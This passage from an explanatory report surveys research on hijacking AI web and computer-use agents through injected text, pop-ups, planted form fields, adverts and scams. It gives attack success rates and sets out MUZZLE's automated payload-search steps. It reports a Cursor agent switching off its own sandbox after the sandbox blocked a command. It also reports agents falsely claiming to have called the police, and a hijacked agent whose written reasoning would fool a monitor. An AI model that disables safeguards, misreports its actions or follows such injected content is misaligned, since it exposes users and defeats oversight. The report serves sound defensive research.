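Model rankings can also change from one safety benchmark to another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because only part of the benchmark selection concerned injection, but the finding is a reason not to treat a good score on one benchmark as a general safety rating.

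### A hidden command in Cursor

Coding assistants increasingly include their own browsers so the agent can preview the website it is building. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reported an attack on Cursor by the security company Forever Security. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking setup button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved with one press of Enter.

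Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can do, blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. In the test, the command only opened the Calculator app, but an attacker could have launched any program with the developer's full privileges. The attack's success depended on the model, and it didn't work every time.

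As with Claude's search for the missing download, the agent treated a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing its task. A sandbox can contain such an agent only if the agent can't switch it off.

Forever disclosed the flaw on 10 September 2026, and Cursor patched it on 1 October without replying to the researchers. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google had acknowledged and was working to fix a similar issue in its coding editor, Antigravity, where injections in the browser agent could lead to code execution.

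### What an isolated machine prevents

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container is lighter and shares the core of the host's operating system, but has its own files and processes. If an agent runs an attacker's program inside either one, the program normally can't read or damage files on the host. It might be able to if the isolation software has a bug or the owner has shared the host's folders with the agent. The owner can delete the virtual machine or container and start again from a clean copy, as researchers do between tests.

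An attacker who runs code inside an agent's container can still use whatever is in it. Rapid7 describes a flaw in browser-enabled sessions of Cursor's Cloud Agent, which Cursor fixed on 31 March 2026. Hostile web content could run code inside the container and reach the files, credentials and GitHub access tokens available to that session. This was an ordinary software flaw, but an injected command running in the same container could have reached the same tokens. The container would have protected the developer's laptop, but not the code on GitHub.

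Isolation protects even less when the harmful step is an ordinary use of an account. In RedTeamCUA, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 27% of the data thefts on RocketChat by sending files through the chat service. Sonnet 5 sent the sales report by email. Both agents used services they needed for their work, so there was no reason for the virtual machine to block them.

Restricting network traffic closes some of these routes. In the 2024 demonstration, the program on Claude's machine had to connect to Rehberger's server before he could control it. A firewall that allowed only approved addresses would have blocked that connection. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web* reports that after a later attack on Claude Code, Rehberger argued that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing traffic.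 According to Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic had replied that Auto Mode, the feature involved, relied on a best-effort classifier and was not a security guarantee.

A firewall can't distinguish a stolen file from a legitimate attachment if both leave through an approved chat service, so Anthropic's advice about accounts matters as much as its advice about machines. If an agent needs to edit one GitHub repository, the developer can give it a token for that repository alone. An attacker who takes over the agent could still damage that repository, but couldn't use the token to access any others.

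## Experiments with pop-ups, fake buttons and other deceptive pages

In Seip and colleagues' tests, a forum answer used deception to lead agents to a malicious plugin, without ordering them to abandon the user's task. Studies of hijacked agents often count this kind of deception together with injected commands, and sometimes with distraction.

### Commands, falsehoods and distractions

Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in a job application. An injected command would be text on the page telling the agent to also enter the user's bank card number. A deceptive element would mislead the agent instead of instructing it. For example, an extra field for the card number could be marked as required, so that the agent wrongly believes the application needs it. A distractor would be irrelevant content, such as a box of recommended jobs, that draws the agent away from the form without anyone intending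 harm.

Strictly speaking, only the command is indirect prompt injection. But the false field can do the same damage, and an attacker can use both on one page.

A command filter searches for text that addresses an AI agent or tries to replace the user's request. The label "Card number (required)" on a job application does neither, and honest checkout pages use the same words. To catch the false field, the filter would need a way to recognize that employers don't need applicants' card numbers. The recommended jobs contain no commands or false statements, so the filter wouldn't flag them.

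### The pop-up experiments of 2024

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to the screens of agents doing ordinary tasks. Each pop-up had a phrase that echoed the user's request, an instruction to click a particular spot, and a banner made to look like an OK button.

The experiments used 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Some agents received only screenshots. Others received screenshots with a numbered tag on each clickable element, along with the accessibility tree. In that tree, the pop-up's image description repeated the phrase and the instruction. The attack success rate was the share of steps with a pop-up showing in which the agent clicked on it.

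| Model | Desktop, screenshots only | Desktop, tags and tree | Web, tags and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.3% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 91.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% | 88.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 100% | 95.3% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 96.0% | 94.8% | 76.8% |

The researchers discarded clicks on the pop-ups and let the agent carry on, but no agent finished more than 10% of the desktop tasks with pop-ups present. Without pop-ups, the later Claude model with tags had finished 58%.

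These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew both the user's request and where the pop-up would appear. Zhang and colleagues then changed one element at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the web:

| Change | Desktop, screenshots only | Desktop, tags and tree | Web, tags and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Pop-up left blank | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fake virus alert in place of the user's request | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
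| Attacker guesses the request from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Instruction doesn't give the position | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Agent told to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
| Agent told to ignore pop-ups and instructions to click | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

The blank pop-ups show that the agents were responding to the text in pop-ups rather than to the box itself. The attack also depended heavily on knowing the user's request, and real attackers usually don't know it.

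Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker doesn't much need to know the pop-up's position. That is true of the agents with tags, but screenshot agents clicked on the pop-up in only 11.3% of steps when the instruction didn't give its coordinates. The researchers attribute the low rate to the agents' trouble locating things on a screen. Newer agents are better at that, so the attack may now work without coordinates.

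Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the agents couldn't tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen. A longer warning that also told agents to ignore instructions to click nearly halved the screenshot agent's clicks on pop-ups, but had no effect on web tasks. It could also make an agent ignore legitimate instructions.

Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but the screenshot agent still clicked on a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks. That rose to 44% after a small change to the pop-up's wording, although the agent clicked in only 10.4% of steps. The per-task figure is the relevant one for attacks that need only a single click, such as one that starts a download.

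Some hijacked agents wrote correct reasoning. In one case, the agent said it would click an airline's departure field, then clicked the coordinates given in the pop-up. A monitor that read only the agent's reasoning would have approved the step.

### Distraction without an attacker

In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models including Qwen-VL, LLaVA and GLM-4V on screens that contained irrelevant material but no attack. The material included pop-up boxes, recommendations and chat messages.

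Asking the models to reason step by step helped them understand the screen but also made them more distracted. Ma and colleagues found that better perception came with more distraction, perhaps because a model that reads more of the screen has more to be distracted by. A pop-up could cover the button the agent needed, and a chat could draw it towards an action unrelated to the request.

The blank pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, because they got in the way even though the agents hardly ever clicked on them. GPT-4 Turbo with tags finished 38% of its desktop tasks instead of 52%.

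### Planted form fields

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on web forms to which an attacker had added duplicate fields for personal data. The user asks the agent to complete the form, and the agent types the data into the attacker's field, either instead of the real one or as well. The attacker needs some control over the page's code. In another version, the attacker tries to obtain the user's whole request rather than a single item such as an address.

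*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives leak rates of up to 70% for this attack and a similar one. Zhang and colleagues describe the planted content in *EIA* as invisible instructions. The attack therefore combines a false field with a command, and its success rate alone can't show which of them caused the leaks.

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later adapted pages from *EIA* into 158 tests. Most had injected text, for example in a hidden part of the page or an accessibility label, but some had none. SeeAct, an open-source web agent, took the unsafe action in 49.4% of the tests with injected text and 50% of those without it.

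Those figures give no evidence that the injected text helped the attacks on SeeAct. In one of the study's examples, a page for choosing courses has an unexplained credit card field, which the agent may fill in as though it were part of the form. The agent might still do so if every injected command were removed from the page.

### Attacks delivered as adverts

An attacker who can't change a page's code may be able to buy ad space on it. *AdInject*, published in May 2025, uses ads to attack web agents whose internal workings the attacker can't see. DoomArena, a framework for testing agents, includes banner ads with instructions hidden in their accessibility labels.

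An advert can deceive an agent without hidden text. The *SecureWebArena* benchmark (2025) includes adverts styled like part of the page's interface so that agents click on them by mistake. It groups these with text injection as attacks on the agent's environment, so a combined score would not show whether an agent was vulnerable to injected instructions or to disguised adverts.

Real adverts often carry a label, which offers some protection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fake OK button with the word "ADVERTISEMENT", clicks by the desktop agents fell from 93.3% to 66.5% of steps with screenshots only, and from 91.8% to 77.9% with tags and the accessibility tree. The researchers note that real labels are usually in small type, so they may offer less protection in practice.

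In *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Johnson, Pham and Le used an algorithm to search for strings of text that would push a model towards a chosen action. They placed the strings in a page's code, and the agent read them through the accessibility tree. This method forced agents to click on adverts and got an agent to give away login details. The algorithm needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the researchers had because they used Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. An attacker can't run the search directly on a closed commercial model.

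### Tricks first made for people

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) starts from scams and web attacks that are older than agents. It lists 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models. The researchers carried out 18 of them. Ten web threats reappeared, often in a stronger form, once page content could influence the agent. The researchers then reproduced 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors.

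The study groups the agents' mistakes into five failure modes and treats the agent as a confused deputy that can't distinguish an attack from a step in its task. Reproducing an attack on several models shows that the weakness isn't limited to one developer's models, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

Wu, Hong and colleagues tested a group of attacks they call AgentBait on five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o. They built 500 tests around shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. Each page used one of five kinds of persuasion to try to make the agent grant an unnecessary permission, download a malicious file, give away personal details, or reveal sensitive data such as a card number.

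The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of tests on average, ranging from 62.6% for Skyvern to 72% for LiteWebAgent. The most effective tactics were an extra step that seemed to belong to the task (76%) and a message that seemed to come from a trusted organisation (75.8%). Rewards worked in 69.8% of tests, claims that most other people had already agreed in 65.2%, and urgency in 62.6%. Shops use the last two on people through messages about other customers and countdown timers. These are common "dark patterns", page designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make.

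The agents also received background facts, some of which contradicted the page. For example, an agent might know that the user's PayPal account was in good standing when the page claimed that PayPal had frozen it. These contradictions barely helped. When the harmful action seemed consistent with the user's goal, attacks worked in 72.4% of tests with a contradiction and 75.2% without one. The agents resisted more often when the action clearly conflicted with the user's goal, but attacks still succeeded in more than half of those tests.

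In a smaller experiment, some agents needed little persuasion to follow an unsafe request. The user asked them to register for a course, and the request appeared at the end of the form. The attack worked in 55% of runs with no persuasive text, 78.4% when the page presented the request as part of registering for that course, and 48.4% when the text named a different course. The percentages are consistent with a dozen runs per agent and wording, so the seven-point drop means little, but the 23-point rise is harder to attribute to chance.

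Agents granted permissions most readily (80.9%) and gave away sensitive data least readily (56.4%). *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports a related failure, in which injected text led browser agents to authorise access that the task did not mention. The models themselves refused more often when asked for card and identity numbers, probably because such data looks sensitive whatever the page says, while a request to use the camera can look like routine setup.

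To check whether simplified pages had made the attacks too easy, the researchers copied pages from 26 real websites and added pop-ups to them. The attack success rate fell by 12.4%, mostly because the agents got lost or crashed on the more complicated pages. In runs that ended in either a successful attack or a refusal, the attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. The researchers chose the most effective kinds of attack for this test, so it is better evidence that the simplified pages were realistic enough than that the overall average success rate is accurate.

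### A supervisor for the agent

Wu, Hong and colleagues also propose a defence called Supervisor, a program that checks the agent's planned actions before the browser carries them out. At the start of a task, it works out from the user's request which actions the agent may take and how sensitive the data it enters may be. Before each action, it uses a language model to check the page against the background facts, and the planned action against those limits. It blocks the action if either check fails.

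Supervisor cut attack success by an average of 78.1% relative to agents without it. In a sample of 100 tests, about 17% of attacks still succeeded, and this rate hardly changed across the seven models used to do the checking. On 500 ordinary web tasks, Supervisor lowered the average completion rate from 81.7% to 79%, and the agents took 7.7% longer. Adding safety warnings to the agents' instructions was the least effective defence tested.

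The approach fits the problem because it checks whether the task needs a card number instead of searching the page for instructions. But the tests suit Supervisor unusually well. In one successful case, a pop-up asked a job applicant for an identity number, and the background facts stated that the official application required no sensitive information, which few users would think to tell their agent.

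The researchers examined 50 failures and found that vague requests caused some of them. If a user says only "complete the form", Supervisor has little basis for rejecting any of the form's fields. The researchers did not establish how Supervisor would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### Guardio's scams on Comet

The AgentBait tests covered only open-source agents. Guardio tested Perplexity's Comet with ordinary scams, including a fake shop, a scam email and a fake login page. CyberInsider reports that Comet carried out its tasks without the judgement a person might use to spot a fake address or a suspicious email.

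Guardio's most elaborate test, PromptFix, adapted a scam that uses fake CAPTCHAs to get people to click. An email linked to a page that supposedly held blood test results behind a standard-looking CAPTCHA. The page contained hidden instructions for the agent. Comet treated the CAPTCHA as one that an AI could solve, clicked the button and started downloading a file.

PromptFix combined a command with a falsehood, so a filter might have caught its hidden text. The same filter would have had less to detect in the fake shop, where the agent only had to mistake the site for a real one. Guardio also refined scam pages by testing them against Comet, as an adaptive attacker would. Its tests show that a shipped product could fail in the same ways as the open-source agents, but they don't provide a success rate to compare with the 67.5%.

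A fake login page is more dangerous when the agent has access to the user's saved passwords. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes agents that opened a phishing page when an attacker told them to, took real login details from a password manager and submitted them. Other agents agreed to a fee of ¥50 and then to requests for ¥3,000 or more, because they judged each request separately.

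Some agents in that study avoided the harm but falsely claimed to have responded to it, for example by calling the police. Such an agent would get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether the attack succeeded.

### Screenshots and page structure

Zhang and colleagues' agents clicked on pop-ups at similar rates on the desktop with or without the accessibility tree, but they responded to different parts of the pop-up. In 50 successful attacks on each kind of agent, the screenshot agent's reasoning mentioned the fake OK button in 52% of cases and the pop-up's echo of the user's request in 2%. The agent with the tree mentioned the button in 6% and the echoed request in 62%. Emptying the pop-up's image description cut the click rate of the desktop agent with the tree from 91.8% to 68.1%.

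*Harness Matters* compared six versions of open-source agents, testing them with seven models. It excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the same action on a harmless page, so that a lack of ability wasn't counted as resistance to the attack.

| Agent | What it reads | Pages adapted from *EIA* | Pages adapted from AgentBait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use (text) | Text | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Browser Use (vision) | Includes screenshots | 40.6% | 36.2% |
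| Agent-E | Text | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| SeeAct | Includes screenshots | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | Includes screenshots | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | Includes screenshots | 39.8% | 42.8% |

The two versions of Browser Use give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in what they read. Using screenshots made almost no difference on the deceptive pages and was associated with a slightly higher rate on the *EIA* pages. The gap between the two versions of Skyvern, which both use screenshots, is much larger.

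An agent's resistance to these attacks depends partly on how often it returns to the user's request. Skyvern 1.0 is instructed to keep its plan tied to that request. When the researchers removed this instruction, the share of remaining attacks that it stopped while planning fell from 70.7% to 54.1%. In Agent-E, one model summarised the page and another planned from the summary, so an injected step could look like part of the task by the time it reached the planner. Giving the planner the user's original words raised the share it stopped from 19.4% to 43.6%.

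Even a good reminder can lose its effect during a task. Skyvern 1.0 at first refused to enter a card number in a job application, but it did not detect that its submission had succeeded and kept retrying. After several attempts, it treated the field as required and filled it in.

### Results on 2026 models

*Harness Matters* partially retested the *EIA* and AgentBait pages. Google's computer-use agent, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, took the unsafe action in 14.3% of the *EIA* tests and 25.5% of the deceptive-design tests. Anthropic's agent, running the older Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 16.7% and 22.1%. Both did better overall than the open-source agents. The retest isn't an independent repetition of either study, because it used adapted pages and came from the group that created AgentBait.

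Newer models in the open-source agents did better on deceptive pages but not on the *EIA* pages. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 46.6% to 34% on deceptive pages and stayed at about 36% on the *EIA* pages. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 33.7% to 22.6% on deceptive pages but rose from 31.2% to 36% on the *EIA* pages. The *EIA* results don't rule out that newer models resist commands better, because agents often filled in the planted fields on those pages without any command.

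The main pop-up and distractor results come from 2024 models, and the AdInject and DoomArena attacks date from 2025. None of the 2026 studies repeats those experiments in their original form. AgentBait is dated 2026, but its 67.5% figure comes from GPT-4o, so it is a poor estimate for an agent on sale at the end of that year.

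## How often agents are hijacked in benchmarks and red-team contests

AgentBait's hijacking rate is 67.5%, and rates in the studies below range from 0% to 100%. Some models resist hijacking better than others, but much of the spread comes from how each study defined an attempt and a success.

### What goes into a benchmark

A benchmark for indirect prompt injection needs an ordinary task from the user, a goal for the attacker, and a place where the attacker could plausibly write. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. In one test, the user asks the agent to upvote a Reddit post, and the attacker wants the agent to change the email address on the user's account. The attacker can write posts and comments like any member, but can't add pop-ups or change the layout.

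The researchers then score security and, separately, whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that refused every request would get a perfect security score.

WASP has 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker as an owner. Each goal comes with two user tasks and two payload styles, which makes 84 tests.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

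Like RedTeamCUA, WASP scores security in two ways. A language model judges from the record of each run whether the agent switched from the user's task to the attacker's, and a script checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

| Agent, without a warning in its instructions | Started the attacker's task | Finished it | Finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
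| GPT-4o, with screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

GPT-4o started on the attacker's task in 36 tests and finished it in three. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed some of its runs by hand and found that it sometimes returned to the user's task. Often it got lost and clicked on irrelevant things while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal, a failure they call "security by incompetence".

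The o1 agent finished about one in five of the attacks it started, compared with one in twelve for GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1 to give the lowest priority to text from tools, which here included the web page, but this evidently didn't stop it from following instructions on the page.

GPT-4o-mini, tested in a different set-up, is the clearest example of an agent that looks safe because it is not very capable. It started on more than half of the 84 attacks but finished none, and it finished fewer than 30% of the users' tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy.

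People mix up the two measures. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on AgentBait, cite WASP as finding attack success rates of 16% to 86%, but those are the rates at which agents started the attacker's task. They finished it in 0% to 17% of cases. As in RedTeamCUA, the rates for starting better indicate what a more capable agent might do if it were no more resistant to injection.

WASP's main payloads mentioned the user's task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet began carrying out 50% of those attacks. When the payloads used generic wording instead, it began 32.1% and completed none. The model's instructions included a warning in both versions of the test.

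### An automated attacker that revises its payloads

WASP's payloads follow fixed templates. MUZZLE, the automated attacker that Syros and colleagues built, adapts each payload to the agent and the site. The operator supplies an agent, a user task and a goal for the attack, and the program then works in three phases:

1. **Find places to inject.** MUZZLE runs the agent on the user's task and records the traffic between the agent and its model. It ranks the parts of the pages that the agent read by how visible they are to the agent, whether an ordinary user could write there, and how much text they hold. It also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal as a normal request, to learn the steps.
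2. **Write a payload.** MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the best spot, such as a comment, and runs the agent again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. It then replaces the placeholder with possible payloads and sends that input straight to the model, without running the browser. It rewrites the payload until the model's next step departs from the user's task.
3. **Test and revise.** MUZZLE plants the payload and runs the whole agent. A language model reads the trace and judges the result. If the agent saw the payload but ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites it. If the payload never reached the agent, or arrived cut short, MUZZLE tries the next spot.

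One successful search took about 15 minutes.

The researchers tested MUZZLE on four applications in a closed network: Gitea, which hosts software projects; Postmill, a forum; Classifieds, a marketplace; and a tool for managing Northwind, a sample business database. The agents were Browser Use and Agent-E, which between them ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B. Neither agent had dedicated defences against injection.

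Syros and colleagues report 44 successful attacks. Their results add up to 100 searches, five for each combination of goal, model and agent. In another 27 searches, the agent started on the attacker's goal but didn't finish it. Each search can involve many payloads, so the 44% success rate is per search, not per payload.

The payloads worked fairly reliably once MUZZLE had found them. In ten runs on each of three applications, they succeeded 26 times out of 30 (86.7%), while WASP's template succeeded six times. The comparison is biased towards MUZZLE, because the researchers chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved.

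Both the payload's location and its wording mattered. In a smaller test on Gitea, payloads never worked in randomly chosen page elements or in an issue's title, which was too short to hold them. In the location MUZZLE chose, WASP's template failed in all five runs, while MUZZLE's own payload succeeded in two.

In three of the successful searches, the attack crossed from one application to another. In two of them, a reply to a marketplace listing led the agent to log in to the database tool and delete a table of orders. In the third, the agent went from managing issues on Gitea to deleting the user's account on Postmill. SOPBench measured leaks of private data into a site the user had sent the agent to, but in these attacks the agent damaged a service the user hadn't mentioned. The agent had no open session on that service and logged in with stored credentials, so the attack would have been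 much harder against an agent without those passwords.

Some agents began an attack but stopped before completing it. GPT-4o started to delete the user's Postmill account in all five searches but deleted it only once, while GPT-4.1 started in four and deleted it each time. Agent-E was more likely to complete an attack than Browser Use. It has one component that plans and another that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the other component has been hijacked.

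### A contest against 13 models

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a contest in which people wrote the payloads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools such as email or shopping functions, 15 for coding agents and eight for computer-use agents. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. They controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal that action. In one, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker tries to make it post a one-star review and report that it posted five stars.

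| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

The other eight models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 VL, Meta's SecAlign-70B and two of Amazon's Nova models. Their rates fell between those of Gemini and Opus, and the GPT models were among the most resistant.

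Attacks on Opus succeeded more often when it was a computer-use agent (1.1% of attempts) than when it was a tool-calling agent (0.6%). Attacks on Gemini as a computer-use agent succeeded 16.2% of the time. These computer-use figures are less certain than the overall ones because they come from only eight scenarios.

Anthropic proposed the contest, and its employees are among the paper's authors, along with employees of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's involvement could have led to a design that favoured Claude. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant different labels, so participants are unlikely to have favoured a particular model.

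The contest tested models rather than finished products. The organisers asked developers to turn off their filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. *INFUSE* (Nguyen et al.) is therefore misleading when it says the contest covered systems "with deployed defenses".

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which agent a victim uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant model available.

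One family of 63 nearly identical payloads worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In these payloads, attackers told the agent that it was inside a simulation, much as LayerX presented the attack on its BioShocking page as a game.

A newer model may resist attacks that worked on its predecessor. The replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers reran them on that same model, so one success doesn't show that a payload is reliable.

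### INFUSE and the program around the model

INFUSE, the October 2026 benchmark for terminal agents, covers more models than the contest. It has 40 user tasks and 56 attacks, from stealing passwords to poisoning software packages. Nguyen and colleagues ran 26,220 attacks without defences on 19 models, including these six:

| Model | Hijacked, according to a language-model judge | Hijacked, according to automatic checks | Finished the user's task under attack |
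|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

GPT-5 was one of the easier models to hijack, even though it was among the best at the users' tasks. It often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step and carried it out along with the user's task.

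Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest hijacking rate of all 19 models according to the judge, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance. A spending limit cut its runs short, which left less time to carry out the attacker's task. Its rate was more than three times as high under the automatic checks. The judge also tended to miss hijackings in a comparison with human reviewers.

The researchers then replayed 456 successful attacks with the same models inside Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, and only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since the contest's attacks often failed on a second run even when nothing had changed. Still, a model's attack success rate in one program is a poor estimate of its rate in another.

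### Attacks that change pixels

An attacker can also target a model with an image that contains no readable instructions. In WebInject and malicious image patches, both from 2025, the attacker makes small changes to the pixels of a page or picture, calculated to make a model that sees them in a screenshot output an action the attacker chose.

The attacker needs access to the model's internal workings to calculate the changes directly. Evtimov and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume full knowledge of an agent, because most web agents are closed. This is a good objection for Claude or ChatGPT, whose models outsiders can't download, but a weaker one for agents that run on open models such as Qwen's, which an attacker can download and study.

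Placing an altered image may be easier than making it work. Evtimov and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an altered product photo made agents favour that product, and any seller on a marketplace can upload a photo. But the site may compress the photo and the browser may resize it, and either could stop the attack from working. Altering the pixels of a whole page requires much more control over the site. For most attackers, plain text takes less effort and already works often enough.

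### What a 1% chance becomes over 100 attempts

Suppose each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The same calculation applies to an attacker who sends one email to each of 100 users. The attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent, although each user's risk is still 1%.

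Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on that model: 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100. (The 63% matches the earlier example by coincidence.)

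The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never succeed in the rest. The average success rate is then 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario still has only a 1% chance of success. Resending a payload the model has already refused adds little to the chance of success for the same reason. Failed attempts may also alert the developer, who can block the payload.

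Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt. In the contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants hadn't run out of ideas by the end.

Neither calculation covers an attacker who practises in private, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation. The victim then receives only the finished payload. If that payload is as reliable as MUZZLE's were in the reruns, the first attempt on the victim will probably succeed.

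The attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Why the rates can't go in one ranking

| Test | What counts as a success | The rate is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | The agent finishes the attacker's task | 84 tests per agent | 0% to 16.7% |
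| MUZZLE | The agent finishes the attacker's task | Searches, each of which can use many payloads | 44% overall |
| Gray Swan's contest | The agent takes the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hides it | Single attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| INFUSE | The injection influences what the agent does | Runs | 3.2% to 41.9% |

The table's rates for MUZZLE's agents and Gemini 2.5 Pro are calculated differently, so the fivefold gap doesn't show that MUZZLE's agents were five times as vulnerable. MUZZLE's figure in effect treats a whole series of attempts as a single try. If Dziemian and colleagues had done the same with one participant's afternoon of attempts, their rates would have been far higher.

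A single contest can produce very different success rates depending on what is counted. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Across all 13 models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 0.5%, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 35% of scenarios. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats for another Gray Swan contest. These two figures are compatible if the first is the share of agents that failed at least once.

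Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the models face the same scenarios and rules. Even then, a spending limit can make a model look safe, as it did for Sonnet 4.6. Developers' own figures are harder still to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI reports a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better, while Anthropic reports how often an adaptive attacker succeeds.

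## What developers measure on their own agents

Developers can test their agents in ways that outsiders can't. They can switch off the safeguards to see how the model behaves without them, and they can attack a model before anyone else has access to it. But they also choose the attacks and decide which results to publish.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat wrote that the company reported separate injection results for coding, browsing and other kinds of work, while other developers didn't.

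### Claude for Chrome in 2025

Before starting a pilot of its Chrome extension in August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, according to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. In one, an email contained instructions for Claude to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene". Anthropic reported that when Claude worked autonomously, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time with the company's older safeguards and 11.2% with new ones.

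Anthropic also tested attacks that exist only in browsers, such as form fields hidden in a page's DOM and instructions in a tab's title. The new safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude-for-Chrome Pilot, Warns of Security Risks*. Anthropic had built some of those safeguards specifically for these attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would stop attacks it hadn't thought of.

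In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan and published results from a harder test. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic gave these attack success rates:

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the pilot | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
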